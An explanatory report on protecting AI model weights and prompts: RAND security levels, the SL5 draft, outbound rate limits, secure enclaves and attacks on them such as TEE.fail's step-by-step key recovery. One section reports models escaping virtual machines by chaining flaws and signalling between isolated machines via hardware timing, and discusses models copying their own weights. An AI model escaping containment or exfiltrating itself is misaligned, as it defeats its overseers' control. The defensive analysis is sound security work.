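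Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also needs the model's architecture, which is how its layers fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

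### Five classes of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The methods include guessing passwords, bribing employees, intercepting the faint signals computers give off, and taking over the building by military force. The list also includes distillation and model extraction, but leaves out poisoned training data and most prompt injection because these rarely help anyone steal the file.

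The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and described the security needed against each.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals who make moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
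| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on the rate of output; four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for Top Secret material; eight layers |

The first four levels describe systems that can "likely" stop the attackers in question. For SL5, RAND asks only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most of these operations. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

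Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. RAND gives the example of a well-defended system whose owner keeps a second, less secure copy of the weights. Classified networks face this risk because the supplier has its own copy of any model it delivers. If the agency's copy is too well guarded, a state can try to steal the supplier's.

### The SL5 draft and its 43 controls

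*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out part of what SL5 would require. The draft, version 0.1, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, skills years ahead of public knowledge and up to $1 billion to spend over several years.

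The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many entries have blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills some of them and adds guidance. For example, the entry on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain commands but lets the organisation decide which. The SL5 draft adds guidance to concentrate on operations that involve the protected models and their encryption keys. A security team that already uses the catalogue can therefore see what it would have to change. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) had already recommended the catalogue's high-impact baseline, or an equivalent, for protecting unreleased weights.

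The draft has 43 controls in ten families. Eleven cover systems and communications, nine cover the supply chain, and the rest cover areas such as access, staff and buildings. The draft includes only measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues intend the full standard to build on the Pentagon's IL6, so IL6 approval alone would not meet SL5.

Under the draft, a developer would train its most sensitive models, and use them internally, on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, smaller isolated networks called Weight Enclaves, each at a single site, would hold the weights and the few systems that must read them. (A secure enclave, by contrast, is a protected area inside a computer.) Researchers would work outside the Weight Enclaves and send requests in.

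### Why buildings, chips and staff come first

The Task Force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A company can tighten its password rules quickly, but it can't build a secure data centre in six months.

The rules for buildings come from those for American intelligence facilities. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Chips take even longer, because designers have to include security features before the design goes to the factory, so buyers can't influence a chip that is already on sale. Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips still fall short, and that manufacturers' security promises exclude physical attacks.

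Staff need vetting before they can be trusted with the weights. The draft divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity and recommends a disclosure form modelled on the government's. Employees at the highest level would repeat the screening every 13 months. But a private company can't see everything a government investigator can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting would be enough against a determined state.

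An intelligence agency already has cleared staff and guarded buildings, so it starts well ahead of its suppliers on both. It has no such advantage with chips, because it buys the same ones they do.

### Four attacks and the controls that stop them

If a foreign intelligence service bribes an engineer who looks after the weights, dual authorisation stops the engineer from releasing them alone. The developer can enforce this by splitting the decryption key between two people, so that both halves are needed. The attacker then has to recruit both people, and if the developer rotates the pairs, it is harder to know which two to approach.

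An attacker who has broken into the wider network may try to plant a program near the weights to copy them. Computers in a Weight Enclave run only programs on an approved list, and developers must test and sign each program before it goes in. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside the enclave. The attacker's remaining option is to get malicious code through the review, which is possible but much harder than running it directly.

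Computers also give off faint radio signals, and a state with good receivers can extract information from them. The draft requires shielded racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power, across a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues also raise the possibility that an advanced model could deliberately vary its computer's emissions to send messages out.

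An attacker may know of a flaw in the device that encrypts traffic between a developer's sites. The draft standard therefore requires two such devices in a row, from different suppliers. If each device had a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw the attacker could use, and the flaws were independent, both would have one in only 1 in 10,000 cases. The flaws would not be independent if both suppliers had bought the same faulty component.

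### Limiting how fast data can leave

All four of these controls could fail, so the draft adds one that does not depend on detecting the thief. Hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave limits how many bytes can leave per second. The weights are far larger than the model's answers, so a suitable limit lets the answers through but makes copying the weights extremely slow.

Sending a 2-terabyte file takes about 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second, but only 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second. The draft lets each developer choose the rate limit, and this choice largely determines whether the defence works.

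| What the thief sends out | Size | At 100 kilobytes a second | At 10 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file, at 16 bits per weight | 2 terabytes | 231 days | 2.3 days |
| The file compressed to 4 bits per weight | 500 gigabytes | 58 days | 14 hours |
| Add-on weights, 1% of the model's size | 20 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 33 minutes |
| 10,750 answers for training a copy | 65 megabytes | 11 minutes | 6.5 seconds |

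Compression cuts the time to a quarter, with some loss of quality that a thief would probably accept. A developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest useful version of the model. The add-on weights are a particular problem for an agency that has used them to store what a model learned from secret files. If the thief can get the main model elsewhere because it is commercial, the add-on may be all they want. The limit does little against distillation, because an insider needs to take out only the model's answers.

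Splitting the file into small pieces and sending them over many months does not get round the limit, because the total number of bytes stays the same. A thief can get round it by using several exits. If ten Weight Enclaves each hold a copy and each allow 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who controls all ten can send a different tenth from each and finish in 23 days, so the developer has to limit the total rate across all copies.

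A thief who physically removes the file avoids the limit. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and carrying it out in ten minutes is equivalent to sending 3.3 gigabytes a second, 33,000 times the lower limit. The draft therefore also requires double doors that admit one person at a time, and at least two authorised people in the secure area whenever anyone is there. Developers sometimes need to move weights between sites, and the draft requires encrypted disks for transfers above the limit, so a stolen disk would be useless without the key.

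Some experts RAND interviewed thought limits on output were extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. How much a limit interferes depends largely on the type of work. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users received one 500-word answer a day, the text would come to about 5 gigabytes. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second allows 8.6 gigabytes a day, but if all the questions came within eight working hours, sending the answers would require about 177 kilobytes a second. A limit of 200 kilobytes a second would be enough, and stealing the weight file would still take 116 days. Agents that produce large amounts of code or images would need a much higher limit.

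Training one model across several sites is harder to do under a limit on data transfer, because the sites must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their rules. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical disks.

### Ideas that no outbound limit can hold

Some of a developer's most valuable secrets are only a few lines long. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published in July, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. They note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who stole 16 months of these improvements could in theory train an equally good model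 with a quarter of the computing.

These ideas are in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, so a developer can't protect them by securing one file. An employee can accidentally give one away in a conversation or at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways such secrets can get out. The experts they consulted rated recruiting insiders and other human routes as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

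Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which gives people access only to the research they need to know about, so that a spy or a careless employee can reveal only part of it. This is much more disruptive than guarding weights, because researchers make progress partly by discussing each other's work. At the two highest of the report's five levels, a developer might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication.

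A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas, which would be reasonable if spies were more likely to go after the weights. Someone who steals an idea still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, while someone who steals weights needs only enough computers to run them. But weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, so an agency that holds a supplier's weights is also guarding some of the supplier's research.

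### How secure the companies are now

Companies say more about their security intentions than about the security level they have reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments on weight security in the policies of 11 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. These commitments show that the companies take theft seriously, but not whether they could stop a criminal gang or a state.

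Outside estimates are also rough. RAND reported in 2024 that many organisations had already introduced many of its measures, especially at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already meet the lower levels' requirements for algorithmic ideas. Both judgements draw on discussions with experts, so they are weaker evidence than an inspection would be.

There is better evidence that the leading companies have not reached SL5. The Task Force, which worked with several of them, treats SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI has tightened its isolation considerably but still considers complete isolation infeasible, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. The SL5 draft would forbid those connections.

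A company's claim to have reached SL5 would be hard to check, because the draft standard lets the company's own security chief approve its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions. Government accreditation would be more convincing, and the Pentagon could presumably ask for it before relying on a supplier.

### The cost, and whether any defence would be enough

OpenAI's security measures fall short of SL5, but they give some idea of the burden the standard would impose. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security for research systems took substantial engineering work and caused significant delays. Closer monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models.

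Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the delay by letting researchers experiment freely outside the Weight Enclaves. They also expect that, as AI research becomes automated, a leading model's value will come increasingly from work inside the company rather than from serving customers. Isolation would probably be less of a burden for a model that never has to serve the public, but companies make money from most of today's leading models by serving customers over the internet. RAND said that supporting such models at SL5 would need more research. Isolating a model is easier on a classified network, because all its users are already on that closed network.

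The more basic doubt is whether any defence would stop a top state operation. RAND's experts ranged from those who thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker to those who thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest. This disagreement suggests that nobody has good evidence. Most of the relevant attacks are secret, and the targets may take years to discover them. Raising the cost of an attack also achieves less against a state that has already paid for its tools and staff, because each further attack costs it little.

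But an imperfect defence can still be worthwhile. Even the most capable states run only a few top-priority operations, so a developer that stops everything below that level has removed most of the danger. Delay also helps, since a thief who needs 231 days to copy a file has to go unnoticed throughout, and the model may be out of date by the end. SL3 and SL4 are therefore well justified for any model worth stealing, while the case for SL5 depends on how much harm a stolen copy could do and will get stronger as models improve.

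### OpenAI's isolation of its own models

AI models have reached outside their developers' test environments. A model that tried to copy its own weights would be a kind of insider, and the outbound limit would slow it as much as it would slow a human thief. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of their controls to work against both, but leave measures specific to misbehaving models to later versions of the standard.

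*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Software sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a further barrier cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. According to TechCentral.ie, the models use a stored copy of the web instead.

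OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Some models escaped from their virtual machines by combining several software flaws, and others passed messages between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. OpenAI contributed fixes to the open-source programs involved, which many other organisations use. It says its monitoring now catches every attempt, but concedes that stronger models may find weaknesses nobody knows about.

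The company therefore combines isolation with other protections. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists four layers: training the model to behave well, isolating it, blocking harmful actions, and monitoring with a rapid response. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed adding a structured, evidence-based argument for the safety of each major training run. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

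OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails. At 10 megabytes a second, a model could send out 350 megabytes in 35 seconds, which is a tiny part of a 2-terabyte weight file but far more than it would need to reveal a research idea.

Detection may take much longer than the stop. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. At the same speed, 36 gigabytes could leave in that hour, enough for a set of add-on weights. By November, according to 凤凰网, the system automatically paused a run if monitoring found that the model had broken through its restrictions and reached the live internet.

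## Running a model on hardware someone else holds: secure enclaves and TEE.fail

A developer can physically secure its own copy of a model, but not a copy it has delivered to an agency, whose administrators could copy the weight file. If the agency instead sends its questions to a server run by the supplier or a cloud company, staff there could read them. *Confidential Prompting* (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024) aims to solve both problems by hiding the prompts from the model's host while keeping the model secret.

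The chip makers' answer is the secure enclave, a hardware-protected area meant to hide code and data even from the machine's operator. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, report that Meta uses enclaves for AI processing in WhatsApp and that Anthropic has developed software for loading models into them. In October 2025, however, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves in current server processors that needs less than $1,000 of equipment. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.)

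### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a supplier delivers an encrypted weight file to an agency but keeps the decryption key.

1. The agency's server starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, inside the enclave. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory, using a key that the server's operating system never receives.
2. During start-up, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
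3. The processor puts the fingerprint and its own firmware version into a report, and signs the report with a key that the chip's maker has certified. This signed statement is the attestation. The graphics processor produces one of its own.
4. The supplier's key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. It sends the decryption key only if everything matches.
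5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the graphics processor over an encrypted link.

On an air-gapped network, the enclave can't contact the supplier, so the key server has to be inside the network. Someone also has to carry in the chip makers' certificates and their lists of chips that are no longer trustworthy.

An enclave doesn't hide prompts from the software running inside it, which the supplier may have written. The agency itself therefore needs to inspect that software and check the fingerprint. This matters less behind an air gap, because the software can't send the prompts out, so on a classified network the enclave mainly protects the supplier.

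Enclaves have gradually expanded to cover more of the machine. Nvidia's H100 graphics processors did not encrypt their own memory or the direct links between them, but the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in 2026, encrypts every link in a rack of 72 graphics processors.

### What the protection costs

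*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares runs of the same work with protection on and off, on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 processors.

| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering on one graphics processor, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Answering on four, well-configured software | About 1.5% |
| Answering on eight, well-configured software | About 3% |
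| Answering with standard, untuned software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight | 10–13% |

The large slowdowns come mostly from a delay of about 12 microseconds on each command to the graphics processor. A test program that sent 181 separate commands at every step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. Bundling the commands cut the slowdown to 4 per cent. Encrypting the traffic between graphics processors also takes time, which is why training slows down more.

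Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and have an interest in reporting low overhead, but their paired design is sound. They did not measure how long start-up or attestation takes. If their figures hold elsewhere, overhead is no longer a good reason to avoid using an enclave when a model answers questions, and the decision depends on how much protection the enclave gives.

### How TEE.fail reads an encrypted secret

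The attackers place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot and record the traffic with a logic analyser, an instrument that captures digital signals. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. *TEE.fail* was the first attack of its kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

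The attackers also need control of the operating system to move the data they want onto the one memory channel they can watch. A malicious operator already has that control, and enclaves are supposed to keep data secret even then. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

The recorded traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext as long as the key is unchanged. If a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one location, an observer sees only two ciphertexts. Once the observer works out what one of them means, they can read every later answer without the key.

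Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to steal a signing key. To sign a report, the processor chooses a random secret number, k, and processes it a few bits at a time, fetching an entry from a small table for each group of bits. The researchers built a dictionary of the entries' encrypted forms, then matched the traffic against it to see which entries the processor fetched and so work out k.

With k, the private key follows from ordinary algebra. A signature of this type contains two public numbers, r and s, related by

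s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n

Here z is a number computed from the signed message, d is the private key, n is a public constant, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. In this arithmetic, k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k. Anyone who knows k can rearrange the equation to find d:

d = r⁻¹(sk − z) mod n

A single signature was enough to recover the key.

### Why one stolen key breaks the chain

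Chuang and colleagues obtained the key that certifies an Intel machine's other attestation keys, from a machine whose security was fully up to date. With it, they could sign a report stating that any software they chose was running in an enclave when it was running on an ordinary computer. The report would have a valid signature and the right fingerprint, so a supplier's key server would send the decryption key. The operator could then copy the weights.

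The attack also affected Nvidia, although the researchers did not break its chips. They presented a genuine attestation from a graphics processor in another computer as if it were their own, along with the forged Intel report. Their chat program for a language model then passed Nvidia's check while running without any enclave protection.

The result for AMD was narrower. In their own summary, Chuang and colleagues report recovering signing keys from a widely used encryption program running inside an AMD enclave, not the AMD attestation keys that the blog Unmitigated Risk lists among those extracted. This is still serious, because a program's keys may protect the data the enclave is supposed to hide.

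An attacker can extract the attestation key from a machine they bought themselves. If the supplier's key server accepts any genuine Intel chip, guarding the agency's servers does not prevent this attack. The attacker would still need the encrypted weight file, but suppliers and agencies may guard it less carefully because it is encrypted.

### The makers' reply, and a partial repair

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation, for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the encryption in existing processors.

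This reply is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company's guards but not all of its administrators. It doesn't help much if a supplier wants to hide its weights from the operator, who has physical access to the machine. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that none of the chip makers states the exclusion prominently, and that many companies make false or misleading claims about the enclaves they use.

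A better encryption method exists, but it is hard to scale to large memories. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, so repeated data looked different each time. They supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, too little for a large language model, while the server version supports a terabyte. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

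Sakurai proposes that the key server also check who owns the machine. Each organisation signs a certificate for the unique number of every chip it controls, and the key server compares that number with the one in the attestation. An attestation forged with a stolen key fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The check adds about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one intended for cloud companies.

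Sakurai's scheme would be an easy and worthwhile addition to a classified deployment, since the agency knows exactly which servers it owns and the supplier could release the key only to those machines. But the scheme assumes that attackers can't physically reach the machines, so it does not protect the supplier from a technician who works at the agency.

### Attacks in 2026 that need no physical access

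In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack on AMD enclaves that the makers can't dismiss as physical, because it uses software alone. It lets a malicious operator read and change an enclave's memory and forge attestations. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) explains that the operator redirects traffic inside the processor during start-up, so that the security processor sets up the protections incorrectly. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack worked every time.

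*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes how to steal the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan was the first generation with AMD's current type of enclave. The chip stores the secret in 256 fuses, which can each change from 0 to 1 but never back. Software can't read the fuses after start-up, but the researchers found that it can still write to them. An attacker sets one fuse to 1 and restarts the machine. If the derived key changes, the fuse was 0; otherwise, it was already 1. Repeating this for every fuse reveals the whole secret.

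AMD replied that it did not need to act, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware has blocked that first step since 2021, but a malicious operator can reinstall the old firmware, steal the secret, and forge a report that the new firmware is running. A cautious supplier would refuse to release keys to Milan processors at all.

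Other flaws are easier to repair. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) attacks AMD enclaves through a feature that lets one processor core run two streams of instructions. An operator can switch this feature off. Shen and Qin report that AMD has issued updates for this and related attacks. The key server must then reject machines that lack these updates.

*TDXRay* describes an attack that recovers the agency's prompts rather than the model's weights. Before a model can process a prompt, software looks up each token's number in a table. The operator of an Intel server can't read the enclave's memory but can detect which parts of it the software uses, and each lookup leaves a recognisable pattern. After observing each prompt only once, Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed text that was on average 91.5 per cent similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 per cent for Gemma 3.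 Protecting the graphics processor doesn't prevent the attack, because the lookup happens on the main processor.

The remedy is a lookup program that uses memory in the same way whatever the prompt. Hornetz and colleagues built one and found the slowdown acceptable. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) also reports that software inside the enclave can mitigate the attack. An agency that sends sensitive questions to a commercial data centre should ask whether its supplier has made this change. Models running on a user's own computer can leak in a similar way. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes recovering both prompts and answers from traces in the processor's cache.

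### Who can open the machine

| Place | Who can reach the hardware | What an enclave adds |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded government facility | Cleared administrators and maintenance staff | Stops an administrator from simply copying the weights, but not a determined technician |
| Commercial data centre | The cloud company's technicians, and governments that can compel the company | Hides the agency's data from most of the company's staff |
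| Captured field device | An enemy with a laboratory and plenty of time | Delay |

In a guarded facility, an interposer wired to a logic analyser would be hard to hide, especially under the SL5 draft's rule that two people must be present. But the supplier has to rely on the agency to enforce that rule, and an agency that wanted the weights could let its own technicians attach the interposer. The supplier therefore depends on its contract for protection against the agency, with the enclave as a safeguard against individual insiders.

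A commercial data centre also has guards, but the agency doesn't choose them. An enclave is most useful here because it greatly reduces how many people could read the agency's data. Relying on an enclave for Secret material would be unwise if a hostile state could recruit a technician.

Guards and contracts don't protect a captured device. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) found that mobile enclaves implement core security concepts very inconsistently. Fault injection means disturbing a chip, for instance with a brief change in voltage, so that it skips a security check. In 2021 Robert Buhren and colleagues used this method to load their own firmware onto AMD server processors and extract attestation secrets.

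### Reading a model from a chip's signals

A chip's power use and faint radio emissions vary with the calculations it performs, so someone who holds a device can learn about the model on it without opening the model's files. In TPUXtract, published in December 2024, researchers at North Carolina State University held a probe over Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip for portable devices. They worked through a model one layer at a time, comparing each layer's signal with those that possible layers would produce and choosing the best match. They recovered details such as the type and size of each layer with 99.91 per cent accuracy.

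TPUXtract recovered a model's structure but not its weights. A language model's structure is less valuable than its weights, because someone who knew only the structure would still have to train the model. Developers of open-weight models already publish the structure.

Péter Horváth and colleagues went further in 2025 with BarraCUDA, which recovered weights from image-recognition networks on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers used in robots and cameras. They guessed values for each weight, predicted how the signal should vary over many inputs, and kept the guess that best matched the recordings. Language models are far larger. At one second per weight, recovering a model with 8 billion weights would take about 250 years. The real time could be much shorter because one set of recordings can be used for many weights. But a large processor performs thousands of calculations at once, which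 makes their signals hard to separate. No one has publicly reported recovering a large language model this way.

An enemy with a captured device would probably choose an easier method. If the device doesn't encrypt its memory, the enemy can copy the weights from it while the model runs. If it does, the enemy can attack the encryption or the key. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

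### Limiting what a captured device gives away

Tamper-evident housings have seals that show whether someone has opened a device. They are useful when the owner can inspect the device before using it again, as with a server in transit or a laptop that goes missing for a day, but not when the device is never returned.

Self-erasing keys are better suited to devices that may be captured. The device stores the model's weights encrypted, and a sensor in the housing triggers a circuit that erases the key if someone cuts through the housing. Erasing the key is almost instantaneous because a typical key is only 32 bytes, whereas overwriting a 2-terabyte file at 5 gigabytes a second would take nearly seven minutes. However, the sensor needs power, and a hard knock could erase the key in the middle of an operation. An enemy who captures the device while it is switched on and unlocked may also be able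 to use the model without opening the housing.

Keys that expire can limit how long someone can use the model on a lost device. The device might have to fetch a new key from headquarters every day, and headquarters would stop sending them once it learned of the loss. But a unit that lost radio contact would also lose its model when the key expired, perhaps when it most needed it. The agency has to balance these two risks when it sets the expiry time. A day may be too short for a patrol but too long for a device holding the names of informants.

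The simplest protection is to send a less valuable model into the field. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to four bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. If it is an unmodified open-weight model, an enemy who captures it gains nothing they couldn't download. Its answers will be worse than a leading model's. The device may still hold secret documents, logs and add-on weights trained on classified files. These are small enough to encrypt under a separate, self-erasing key, and the agency can leave out any the mission doesn't require.
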